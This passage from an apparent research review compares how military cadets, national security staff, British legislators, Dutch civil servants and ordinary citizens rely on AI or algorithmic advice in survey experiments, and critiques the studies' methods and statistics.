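Recruiting is easier at military colleges because a whole class of officers is already in the room. Friedman recruited his 1,894 officials this way, and Kahn and colleagues did the same with their cadets. Fewer people decline to take part, but everyone in such a sample is at a similar career stage. Researchers usually have to approach legislators one at a time, and a staff member may fill in a questionnaire sent by email. Partly for this reason, Guntermann and Lenz expected in-person studies to give different results, but the share of significant differences was much the same.

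Surveys of "foreign policy leaders" cover a broader group. Those run by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, an American research organisation, include people from government agencies, Congress, universities, think tanks, the media and interest groups. People outside government influence which options officials consider, but few will ever have to judge whether a missile warning is real.

A small difference between citizens and the elites in a sample may therefore be weak evidence about those at the very top. If a trait that changes how people respond to advice increases with rank, mid-career officials will have less of it than generals and ministers, so their results could match the public's even if a general's would not. See and colleagues found that people with more power take less advice, which suggests that this could happen with AI.

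Researchers can partly make up for the shortage of elites by studying the relevant traits among citizens, as Logan did with knowledge of nuclear weapons. They estimate c and d in the equation above from citizens who differ in X, then use the equation to predict results for officers. The method is cheap and gives large samples. But the predictions may be wrong if officers lie far outside the range of X found among citizens, as they probably do for command experience, or if knowledgeable citizens differ from others in ways the researchers have not measured.

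### From preferences to performance

Experiments on foreign policy typically describe a threat, a country's reputation or a number of likely casualties and ask what the participant would support. These questions usually have no correct answer, so it is unsurprising when leaders and citizens with the same motives respond similarly. Curtis Bram, for example, found in five experiments that local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were about equally willing to entrench their own party's power. Professional skill gives politicians no obvious reason to want this less.

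Some questions about AI are of the same kind. If an experimenter gives everyone identical advice and varies only the label, "AI" or "human analyst", the result may depend mostly on general feelings about machines. Kertzer's record is relevant to such a study, and it suggests that the citizens' result is a reasonable first guess about officers but has a real chance of being wrong.

When advice can be right or wrong, how often people should switch to it depends directly on their own skill. Suppose an experimenter improves the aid's accuracy from 70 to 90 per cent and tells both the novice, who is right 55 per cent of the time, and the expert, who is right 75 per cent of the time. Under the switching rule, the novice's switching rate should fall slightly, from 48 to 46 per cent, while the expert's should rise from zero to 30 per cent. The treatment affects them differently even though neither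 is biased for or against machines.

High rank does not guarantee skill at a specific task. In one lobbying experiment that Guntermann and Lenz re-examined, experienced parliamentarians performed worse than students. An officer who has spent years in logistics may be no better than a member of the public at reading infrared data.

Similar responses therefore mean something different here than in studies of threats and casualties. If officers are much better than citizens at a task, and both groups react to a more accurate aid in the same way, at least one group is relying on it too much or too little. Researchers can use the aircraft-identification task, which both cadets and citizens have now attempted, to find out which group is doing so.

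## The same identification task given to the public and to West Point cadets

Horowitz and Kahn designed the aircraft identification task for the public and ran it in 2022. In May 2025, they and Laura Resnick Samotin of the United States Military Academy at West Point gave the same task to cadets there. Every aircraft is either friendly or hostile, so each piece of advice is either right or wrong. The two surveys can therefore measure both how often people accept a machine's advice and how well they use it.

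### The aircraft task step by step

Participants first learn to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They practise on five aircraft, with a clear view and no time limit, and find out after each one whether they were right.

In each of the ten trials that follow, the participant has seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft as friendly or enemy. A message then gives the identification made by a team member, which is an AI algorithm in some trials and a human analyst in others. The message also describes the team member either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or as still being tested and trained. The participant then sees their first answer again and confirms or changes it.

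In the first five trials, enough of the aircraft is visible for a careful participant to check the advice by comparing the aircraft with a guide. The last five trials are harder, and some hide one of the three features completely.

The survey assigns each trial at random to one of nine conditions. Eight of them combine the type of adviser, the stated amount of testing and whether the advice is correct. In the ninth, participants learn that their team cannot reach them, and their first answer stands. AI advice therefore appears in about four trials out of nine, and half of it is wrong, whether the algorithm is described as having had "extensive testing" or as still in training.

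Kahn and colleagues point to a real crew that faced a similar choice, aboard the American warship USS *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

### What 9,000 citizens did

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults each in Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, South Korea, Japan, Australia and the United States. They published the results in *International Studies Quarterly* in March 2024. The Russian and Chinese samples covered only city dwellers.

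They registered four predictions in advance and report support for all four. The first was that people with the least background in AI would be averse to its advice, people with a middling background would rely on it too much, and people with the most would rely on it about as much as they should. The other three were that people would switch more often if they trusted AI in general, more often if the adviser had been tested more, and less often if they were confident in their own ability.

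The first prediction draws on the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know a little about a subject to overestimate how much they understand. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into an index from 0 to 1. In their statistical model, the chance of switching after AI advice is 20 per cent for people with the lowest score, rises to 25 per cent in the middle and falls to 16 per cent at the top.

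These switching rates follow a curve, but that does not mean bias does. It is hard to see why people who switch 16 per cent of the time should count as appropriately reliant on AI if those who switch 20 per cent of the time count as averse to it. Under the switching rule, the right rate depends on how accurate each person is without help.

The fall to 16 per cent also seems to lie beyond the data. In the model, an index score of x changes the log-odds of switching by

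1.289x − 1.547x².

Starting from 20 per cent at x = 0, the formula peaks at about 25 per cent near x = 0.42 and falls to 16 per cent at x = 1. But the highest score in the survey was 0.86, where the formula gives about 19 per cent, almost the same as for people with no background. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so the upper half of the curve is based on few people. The raw averages also rise and then fall, but they peak earlier, at around 0.2. The evidence that a little knowledge makes people switch more is therefore stronger than the evidence that a lot of knowledge makes them switch less than people with none.

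Horowitz and Kahn's other analysis of AI background separates switches that corrected a mistake from switches that introduced one, so it is more informative about calibration. Among people who had done badly during practice, about half of the switches after AI advice were corrections for those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. Knowledge of AI may therefore help people choose which advice to take, even if it hardly changes how much they take.

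Participants switched slightly more often when an adviser was said to be more thoroughly tested, but the increase was less than two percentage points for both AI and human advisers. People who distrusted AI took little notice of how much testing an algorithm had been through, while more trusting people clearly responded to it. Participants with perfect practice scores switched about 20 per cent of the time after advice from an extensively tested algorithm and 16 per cent after advice from one still in training. Those who had failed every practice round switched more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, and the amount of testing made little difference to them.

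### Why the researchers expected officers to behave like citizens

Horowitz and Kahn gave several reasons for studying the public. Foreign-policy elites did not have decades of experience with AI that might have given them different habits. Fairly junior military personnel identify aircraft, so the views of senior White House officials matter less here than they would for a decision about war. The researchers saw no reason to think that these personnel would perform the task differently from anyone else. Comparable elite samples from nine countries would also have been hard to recruit, and national differences among the elites could have made the results harder to interpret.

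The practice rounds directly test whether military people differ from the public on this task. Citizens correctly identified an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft, or 53 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Under the switching rule, trained personnel who could do much better than that should take the advice less often.

### What the cadets did

The director of West Point's compulsory introductory course in international relations emailed 529 cadets to ask for volunteers, and 236 completed the survey. The director offered extra credit worth 0.1 per cent of the course's marks for finishing it. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The average age in both groups was about 22 or 23.

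Kahn and colleagues considered why military people might show more or less automation bias than the public. Officers under pressure to act quickly could hand too much of the work to software, particularly if they knew their own limits better than the software's. But cadets learn about military technology and AI and expect to use such tools in combat, which might make them less biased. The researchers predicted less algorithm aversion among cadets in either case, because military training encourages people to use decision aids.

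The cadets viewed AI more favorably than the public in some ways and less favorably in others. Their net agreement (the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed) was +80 that AI is exciting, compared with +62 for the public, but −7 that it is more accurate than humans, compared with +27. They were also more likely to call AI dangerous and less likely to call it sinister. Their overall trust score was almost the same as the public's, 0.61 compared with 0.59, so a general question about trust would not have revealed most of these differences.

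The main results were as follows.

| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| AI background index (0 to 1) | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Switched after AI advice | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Switched after human advice | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Switched, adviser extensively tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Switched, adviser still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, easier trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
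| "Rejected" correct AI advice, easier trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Model estimate: followed AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets switched their answers about half as often as the public. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested, while the young, university-educated citizens hardly responded to the amount of testing.

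The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public did, but the two groups scored nearly the same on algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets are better calibrated than the public, but that whatever protects them from bad advice does not make them more willing to accept good advice.

The two estimates of how often people followed wrong advice use different denominators. The 9.0 per cent for the public and 3.9 per cent for the cadets are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was correct. The 18.2 and 8.3 per cent come from a model that covers only wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. The model's 95 per cent confidence intervals, 15.0 to 21.3 for the public and 4.4 to 12.1 for the cadets, do not overlap, but the cadets' result comes from only 20 instances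 of following wrong advice.

### What the error rates count

Researchers can measure how often people reject advice only in trials where the advice contradicts the person's first answer. Kahn and colleagues say they selected such trials, but their totals suggest they also counted trials in which the AI agreed with the participant from the start. They do not discuss this, so what follows is an inference from their published counts.

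The 702 citizens each completed five easier trials, and four-ninths of these should have included AI advice. That makes

702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 trials,

close to the 1,592 that the researchers report. For the 236 cadets, the same calculation gives 524, and they report 516. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted a participant about half the time, however skilled the participant was. If the researchers had kept only disagreements, they would have had about 780 trials for the public and 262 for the cadets.

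Disagreements from all ten trials would also come to about 1,560 and 524, but Kahn and colleagues state that they used only the easier trials. The model estimates support the same conclusion. If 20 errors are 8.3 per cent of the cadets' trials with wrong advice, there were about 241 such trials, a little under half of the 516, as one would expect if the total included every easier trial with AI advice. If the total included only disagreements, that share should have been larger, because people who are usually right will mostly disagree with wrong advice.

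The effect on the aversion score is large. A participant who identified every aircraft correctly and never changed an answer would have no reason to switch in the half of trials where the AI agreed with her. A count of everyone who did not switch after correct advice would still record each of those trials as a rejection, giving her a score of 50 per cent for algorithm aversion even though she never rejected correct advice. The reported scores of 45.1 and 44.4 per cent are close to this maximum, so their similarity may show only that most people in both groups kept their first answer.

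The error has the opposite effect on measured automation bias. Someone who has already misidentified the aircraft cannot switch to the AI's wrong answer, because it is the same as her own. Including these trials makes automation bias look rarer than it is among people who could have been misled. This probably understates the public's bias more than the cadets', since the public made more mistakes of their own in practice.

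The size of the correction depends on how often people were right before they saw the advice, which Kahn and colleagues report for the practice rounds but not for the timed trials. The table shows what their counts would imply if people were as accurate as in practice, and if both groups were right 65 per cent of the time. Both cases assume that exactly half the AI advice was correct.

| Accuracy before advice | Group | Switched to wrong advice when right at first | Switched to correct advice when wrong at first |
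|---|---|---|---|
| As in practice: 52% | Public | 35% | 20% |
| As in practice: 77% | Cadets | 10% | 49% |
| Assumed: 65% | Public | 28% | 28% |
| Assumed: 65% | Cadets | 12% | 32% |

About 258 of the cadets' 516 trials should have included correct advice. The researchers counted 229 rejections, which leaves 29 switches to the correct answer. If the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time at first, they were initially wrong in about 59 of these trials and switched to the correct answer in 49 per cent of those.

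The cadets resist wrong advice much better than the public under both assumptions. The difference in aversion is far less certain. If the cadets had received ten fewer pieces of correct advice, the 49 per cent figure would fall to about 33. The cadets could well have been less averse to good advice than the public, as Kahn and colleagues originally predicted, without this showing in the published score. The researchers could check this by recalculating both rates from the trials in which the AI contradicted the participant.

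The paper's summary tables give switching rates of 23 per cent for the public and 14 per cent for the cadets, while its main text gives 11.6 and 6.5 per cent. The lower figures may count only some kinds of switch, but Kahn and colleagues do not explain the difference. Cadets switch a little over half as often as the public by either set of figures, so the comparison between the groups holds. However, a planner could not reliably predict how often cadets change their minds, because the rate could be one trial in seven or one in fifteen.

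The other puzzle is the test statistic behind the claim that aversion is significantly more common than automation bias within each group. The researchers used McNemar's test, which compares two counts b and c with the formula (b − c)²/(b + c). The result can't exceed b + c, which is 249 for the cadets' counts of 20 and 229, but the reported value is 339. The published counts do reproduce the reported test of the difference in automation bias between cadets and the public.

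### Whether the cadets were better calibrated

How much participants should have relied on the advice depended on their skill, because the advice was right only half the time. Always following it would give a score of 50 per cent, slightly below the 52 per cent a typical citizen scored in practice but far below a typical cadet's 77 per cent. The cadets therefore had a much stronger reason to keep their own answers, and would have switched less than the public even if both groups had held identical views of AI.

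Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and still found a large gap. However, five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. Someone who is right 77 per cent of the time has about a one in three chance of getting three or fewer out of five. Adjusting for these scores therefore removes only part of the influence of skill, which may still explain some of the remaining gap.

The cadets listened more to an adviser with extensive testing, which Kahn and colleagues connect to the academy's aim of teaching "justified confidence", meaning trust that matches a system's real accuracy. This response is sensible when nothing else is known about the adviser, but in this experiment the extra testing did not make the advice any better, so the cadets gained nothing from it. To show that the cadets' trust matched the system's accuracy, the researchers would have had to make the well-tested adviser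 right more often.

Extensive testing raised switching by 3.9 points among the cadets and 0.3 points among the young citizens. This 3.6-point difference is probably real. The margin of error would be about 2.6 points either way if every trial were independent, but it is somewhat wider because each person contributed up to ten trials.

The cadets may have paid attention to testing because they were good at the task, rather than because of their military education. In the nine-country survey, citizens with perfect practice scores also switched more when the algorithm advising them was well tested, while testing made no difference to those who had failed every round. People who were close to guessing had less reason to care how well the algorithm had been tested, and may not have read the message carefully.

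### Other reasons for the gap

OpenAI released ChatGPT during the three years between the two surveys, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that this must account for some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI. They defend the comparison on three grounds. First, identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, so the task was no easier in 2025 than in 2022. Second, it is unclear whether the average person's understanding of AI has changed much. Third, the most important difference between the groups is the cadets' training, which the age of the public data does not affect.

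The first argument covers people's ability to identify aircraft but not their willingness to take a machine's advice. Three years of using chatbots could have made people more trusting, or taught them that a confident answer can be wrong. The second argument is weakest for the people in this comparison, since university-educated adults under 26 are among the most likely to have taken up the new tools. A new survey of young adults would show whether the public has changed.

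Nationality is another possible explanation. All the cadets attended an American academy, while the 702 citizens came from nine countries. If each country contributed equally, only about 78 of the citizens were in the United States. The model does not adjust for country, so some of the apparent effect of military background could be due to nationality. Comparing the cadets only with young Americans would avoid this problem, but would require a larger sample of young Americans.

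The groups also differed in sex and education. Men made up 72 per cent of the cadets and 43 per cent of the public sample. Fifty-nine per cent of the cadets had a background in science or engineering, compared with 36 per cent of the public. In the nine-country survey, women switched about three percentage points more often than men. Kahn and colleagues controlled for sex, which had no significant effect on automation bias in their model.

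Motivation could matter more than any of these. The cadets took the survey at the request of their course director and might have seen it as practice for their future profession. Members of the public completed it for a survey company. Their practice score suggests that many did not understand the task or try very hard. A person who clicks at random will change half of her answers, and some of the changes will look like automation bias. An attention test or a payment for each correct answer would help separate poor judgement from lack of interest.

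The cadets scored higher on the index of AI background, and Kahn and colleagues say this places them "further along the curve towards accurate calibration". But their average score of 0.41 is almost exactly at the peak of the curve fitted to the nine-country survey. The new study weighted the index differently, so the scores are not fully comparable. Even so, the curve gives no reason to expect people at 0.41 to switch half as often as people at 0.25. AI background also had no significant effect on automation bias in the model that compared cadets with the public.

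Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training made the difference. Defense One reported the study less cautiously, under the headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). The study did not randomly assign cadets to training or compare them with untrained cadets. The academy also selects its students, who may already have been more careful than their peers when they arrived. An experiment that gave half of a new class an extra AI course, then tested everyone on the aircraft task, would provide much better evidence about what training can do.

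### From cadets to officers

West Point cadets become second lieutenants when they graduate, many years before any of them might advise a president. Horowitz also told Defense One that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". He and his colleagues want to repeat the experiment with non-commissioned officers, members of other branches, and mid- and late-career officers, any of whom might be more or less prone to automation bias than cadets.

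Other military samples may respond differently to other tasks. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) describes an experiment in which Israeli personnel were strongly averse to AI targeting advice.

The aircraft task resembles an operator's work more than a president's, and the cadets resisted wrong advice in trials where they could check it. That resistance may not extend to decisions where the advice can't be checked.

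The experiment also gave participants little chance to form a habit. They saw at most ten pieces of advice, from advisers whose type and amount of testing kept changing. Half of the advice was wrong, and a real decision aid has to be right much more often than that to be useful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who has worked for months with a reliable system might therefore be easier to mislead than a cadet who has just started using an unreliable one.

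Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their aversion score cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer, since both lead a person not to switch. This acknowledgement partly answers the objection about the counts, but a confident person who disagrees with the AI is still different from a person whose answer the AI has just confirmed.

In the trials without advice, participants had no second chance to answer. The experiments also measured only errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and not errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Officers in a warning centre could make either error, and experience may not protect them from errors of omission. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a study in which experienced pilots were more prone to these errors than inexperienced ones.

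Standing procedures could also lead the armed forces to rely too much on an algorithm, even if every operator, working alone, would have judged it well. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory, where researchers could vary the orders as well as the advice.

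## Other experiments that put the same questions to professionals and lay people

The West Point cadets changed their answers about half as often as young civilians did, and followed wrong advice less often. Other researchers have compared lay people with American national security staff, British members of parliament and Dutch civil servants. The national security staff and the civil servants received advice they could accept or reject, much as the cadets did. The members of parliament reacted to an enemy who had handed a decision to a machine, so their answers are weak evidence about how much they would trust their own machine.

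### How far national security professionals move towards a forecast

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people to estimate a number, showed them advice and let them revise their answer. In most of their experiments they measured reliance as the weight on advice:

(final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

Suppose an officer puts the chance of an attack at 20 per cent, a program puts it at 80 per cent, and she revises her estimate to 40 per cent. She has moved 20 of the 60 points towards the advice, so her weight on advice is about 33 per cent. If she could only answer "attack" or "no attack", she would have said "no attack" both times and her switching rate would have been zero. Weight on advice therefore measures partial movement that the aircraft task does not record. It cannot be calculated when the first estimate already equals the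 advice.

Lay people gave more weight to a number when they thought it came from an algorithm. When they guessed how heavy a person in a photograph was, the average weight on advice was 45 per cent for an algorithm and 30 per cent for other people, although everyone saw the same advice. The averages were 37 and 21 per cent for forecasts of song rankings, and 38 and 26 per cent for guesses about romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers who specialise in judgement to predict the romance result. On average, they wrongly expected people to favour the human advice, by 14 points.

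The experiment with professionals compared 301 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, with 70 Americans who worked in national security. A government employee had passed the survey to email lists in the field, and most of those who answered were federal employees or contractors. Both groups guessed the weight of the person in the photograph and forecast three events:

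- whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016
- whether a North American country, the EU or an EU member would impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage before the end of 2016
- whether Britain would formally begin leaving the EU before July 2017.

The forecasting advice was the average prediction from a public forecasting tournament. Some participants read that it came from the tournament's forecasters, and others read that it came from "an algorithm".

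The professionals took much less advice than the lay people. Logg and colleagues chart the averages for each task without giving the figures, but they write that the professionals stayed below the 30 per cent or so that is usual in such research. They report a gap of 0.6 standard deviations between the groups. If individuals varied as much as in the photograph and romance experiments, where the standard deviation was between 27 and 37 points, that would be roughly 16 to 22 points.

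The label also affected the groups differently. Lay people gave the algorithm's advice more weight than the human forecasters' advice, while the professionals heavily discounted both. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.025), but the analysis included only 61 professionals, or about 30 for each label. The difference may also depend partly on the scale, because a label that raised everyone's weight on advice by a quarter would add ten percentage points for people who start at 40 per cent but only five for people who start at 20 per cent.

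The professionals discounted human advice too, so overconfidence or being used to giving orders explains the gap between them and lay people better than resentment of machines does. Logg and colleagues cite a similar finding from law, where experienced attorneys gave less weight than law students to a second opinion about a verdict.

Sixty-seven of the 70 professionals were men, compared with about half of the lay sample, and the professionals were seven years older on average. The main analysis adjusted for neither sex nor age, only for how sure people were that they knew what an algorithm is. People who were more sure of this took less advice from either source.

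### Whether the discounting made the professionals less accurate

Logg and colleagues conclude that it did. They scored the three forecasts with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event is

2 × (forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.5, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2. The two groups did about equally well when they thought the advice was human. When they thought it came from an algorithm, the lay people did better than the professionals.

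However, the advice itself scored an average of 0.68, worse than the 0.5 that anybody could have earned by answering "50 per cent" each time. Tesla fell 3,770 cars short of the target, so the advice of 20 per cent scored 0.08. Britain began the process of leaving in March 2017, so the advice of 54 per cent scored 0.42. The sanctions came on 29 December 2016, days before the deadline, so the advice of 12 per cent scored 1.55.

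Whether giving this advice more weight helped depended on a person's initial forecast. The table uses a hypothetical forecaster who starts at 60 per cent on every question.

| Question | Score if she ignores the advice | Score with 25% weight | Score with 50% weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla (advice 20%, did not happen) | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Sanctions (advice 12%, happened) | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
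| Brexit (advice 54%, happened) | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

She would have done best to ignore the advice, but someone who began with high odds for Tesla and low odds for Brexit would have gained from it.

The best support for Logg and colleagues' conclusion is that they assigned the labels at random. Professionals who saw the "algorithm" label should have started with much the same forecasts as those who saw the human one, so bad starting forecasts alone cannot easily explain why professionals fell behind only under the algorithm label. But that pattern was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042), and it rests on three events. If the sanctions had come a week later, the advice on that question would have scored 0.03 and taking it would have looked wise. A few thousand more Teslas would have made taking the advice on the Tesla question look unwise. The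 sanctions advice may still have been good, because events with a 12 per cent chance do sometimes happen, but it would take dozens of questions to show that.

Discounting the advice was more clearly a mistake in the photograph task, where the advice was 163 pounds and the correct answer was 164. Anyone who started far from that answer lost accuracy by discounting the advice. Lay people made the same mistake, but less than the professionals did. In a further experiment, with 671 people, the algorithm's estimate drew on the guesses of 314 others. Participants would have done best to adopt it completely, but they gave it a weight of 34 per cent.

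The forecasting questions date the fieldwork to 2016, and *Theory of Machine* (Logg, 2017) already reported that national security experts relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did. The "algorithmic" advice in 2016 was a single unexplained number, the average of other people's forecasts. A current language model can give reasons for its forecast and answer objections. Those reasons might persuade professionals who would discount a number alone, or might let them find errors they could not have detected from the number.

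### British legislators and an automated nuclear threat

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked in *Delegating Destruction* whether a nuclear threat is more convincing when a machine will carry it out. Their scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, Russian AI systems will launch automatically if early-warning sensors detect a NATO attack, and Western intelligence confirms that the system is on.

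The idea comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A leader who gives the launch decision to a computer makes a similar commitment, because knowing that the threat could be suicidal to carry out would not deter a computer.

Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed 800 British citizens in September 2023 and about 1,060 more in February 2024. YouGov, a polling company, put the scenario to 117 members of parliament in October 2024. The table shows how automation changed each group's answers.

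| Outcome | Citizens, 2023 | Citizens, 2024 | Members of parliament, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia carries out the threat | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change (about 39% in both versions) |
| Support for defying the threat | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 points |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant change |

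Automation led citizens, but not legislators, to think Russia was more likely to attack. Yet the legislators became less willing to defy the threat. Among citizens in the 2023 survey, support for using missiles or aircraft stayed between 42 and 47 per cent, so automation cannot have lowered it by more than about five points. Legislators therefore seem to react less than citizens to automation if a study measures only beliefs, but possibly more if it measures only policy preferences.

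Schwartz and Horowitz warn that differences in design make the groups hard to compare. Each citizen read one of the two versions, while each legislator read both in random order. If the legislators had been split between the versions, with only about 58 reading each, a nine-point drop would have been within the margin of error. Having each legislator read both avoided this problem, but a legislator who has just answered "40 per cent" may repeat the figure to be consistent. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research suggesting that such worries are overstated, and the same legislators did change their answers about policy.

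The wording also changed. Citizens in the 2023 survey read that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence in 2024 because a real system might allow someone to override it. The legislators read the milder 2024 text, so the 2024 citizens are the fairer comparison. The 12.3-point rise came from the 2023 group.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that legislators backed down from a threat they found no more believable because automation made them less certain of their best guess, without changing it, and they chose the safer course. This explanation works only if legislators also dislike uncertainty for its own sake, since if the best guess is 39 per cent in both versions, the expected damage is the same however uncertain the guess. Alternatively, they may have thought it easier to justify retreat to voters by pointing to an unprecedented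 machine, which would not explain citizens' choices because citizens don't answer to voters.

None of these results measures deference to AI, because the automated system belongs to an adversary and gives the participant no advice. The question about accidents comes closest to measuring trust in automation. Citizens thought an automated system was more likely to launch by mistake, but legislators did not. Schwartz and Horowitz think policymakers may have more faith than citizens in the testing a country would do before activating such a system. If policymakers have the same faith in their own country's systems, they could be more willing than citizens to believe an AI warning, but the study did not test this.

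The AI in this scenario also differs from the systems officials are likely to consult. It is an imagined launch mechanism that could run on fixed rules, like the Soviet Union's semi-automatic Dead Hand. That system would have passed launch authority to a junior official in a bunker if nuclear explosions had cut off the leadership. Horowitz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that current concern about AI and nuclear weapons centres on large language models and other frontier systems. A model that summarises intelligence for a minister raises questions of persuasion and error that a launch mechanism does not.

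### Dutch civil servants and advice that fits a stereotype

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, two with citizens (605 and 904 people) and one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants used a prediction of school teachers' performance to make a decision about the teachers' contracts. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Further information about the teachers gave participants reason to doubt the prediction.

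Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias by checking whether people followed the algorithm more readily than the human expert despite these warning signs. Neither citizens nor civil servants did. This test can miss overreliance, because people who follow a bad prediction equally often from either source show no preference for the algorithm but still rely on it too much.

The second experiment with citizens and the one with civil servants also tested for selective adherence, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's term for following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. The citizens were more likely to act on an unfavourable prediction when it fitted a stereotype about an ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human. The civil servants did not show this pattern.

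Professional norms might explain the difference, but so might timing. The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using a discriminatory algorithm. The government resigned over it in January 2021. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination and biased algorithms. If so, the result may hold only in the aftermath of such a scandal.

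The size of the difference between the two groups is also uncertain. The effect of the stereotype would have to differ by more than about eight percentage points between the 904 citizens and the 1,345 civil servants to be statistically significant, assuming that half of each sample saw a case that fitted the stereotype and that about half of all participants followed the advice. This is far more precise than most comparisons with elites, but it could still miss a stereotype effect that was five points smaller among civil servants.

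Selective adherence would matter in a crisis because a warning can fit a stereotype about a country. An officer who expects aggression from one adversary and restraint from another may accept an AI assessment about the first but question the same assessment about the second. She could follow advice at a moderate rate overall while trusting it too much for one country and too little for the other. The aircraft task and the forecasting experiment would not detect this because neither varied whom the advice was about.

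The algorithm in the Dutch experiments produced a score for each person, as many systems in public administration still do. It could not hold a conversation or adapt its advice to the official's replies. The comparison is therefore more useful for programs that give simple risk ratings, such as one that marks a radar track as probably hostile, than for conversational assistants.

### Task, feedback and the meaning of "expert"

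In the two experiments with cadets and national security staff, everyone had to commit to an answer before seeing advice, and the professionals relied on the advice less than lay people did. In the Dutch experiments, participants saw the prediction along with the other evidence, and civil servants, like citizens, treated the algorithm and the human expert the same way. Having a first answer to defend may bring out professionals' confidence.

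Logg and colleagues found something similar among lay people. They offered 403 participants a bonus for an accurate estimate of how a state ranked in air travel, and let them choose whether an algorithm's estimate or a person's would determine it. Eighty-eight per cent chose the algorithm when the alternative was another participant's estimate, and 66 per cent did when it was their own. Participants chose before seeing the information about the state or forming an estimate, so even the prospect of giving their own answer reduced the algorithm's appeal. Nobody has tried this with officers. If the effect is stronger among them, a warning centre could change how much its staff rely on an AI aid by deciding whether they see the aid's conclusion before or after they record their own.

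Reluctance to take advice can help or hurt, depending on how accurate the advice is. The cadets had good reason to keep their own answers, because the advice was right only half the time. The national security staff had no such reason in the photograph task, where the advice was almost exactly right. Neither group knew how accurate its adviser was.

Feedback might change how much advice professionals take. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less likely to choose it, even over a less accurate human. Logg and colleagues point out that people in those experiments were willing to use the algorithm until they saw it err. In the comparisons between professionals and lay people, participants were never told how well the advice had done. Professionals may already have years of such feedback from work, which could be one reason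 they start out more sceptical. An experiment could show both groups the same record of an aid's successes and failures, then measure whether the gap in how much they use its advice narrows.

People who make geopolitical forecasts or assess missile warnings get little feedback in real life. Logg and colleagues note that the accuracy of some forecasts remains unknown for years, and an early-warning crew may never see a real attack. Officials would therefore have to learn about an aid from exercises and test results.

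The studies also differ in whom they count as experts. The national security staff rated how often they made forecasts at work at an average of 3.7 on a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day), compared with 2.3 for the lay sample. Although they forecast more often, they were no more accurate than the public when given human advice. The members of parliament held political power, but Schwartz and Horowitz say that the average member is far from a nuclear expert. The Dutch civil servants had experience in administration rather than defence.

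Only the aircraft experiment measured people's skill at the task before they saw any advice. But Logg and colleagues collected each participant's first forecast, so they could compare the two groups' accuracy without advice.

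## Survey experiments on officers and officials alone

The American and British comparisons included a total of 423 cadets, national security staff and members of parliament. Other researchers have surveyed many more soldiers, or much more senior ones, but no one outside the military.

An experiment on officers alone shows how officers react to what the researcher varied, but not whether citizens would react differently. If labelling a report "AI" makes officers ten percentage points less likely to approve a strike, the same label might change citizens' approval by ten points, twenty, or not at all.

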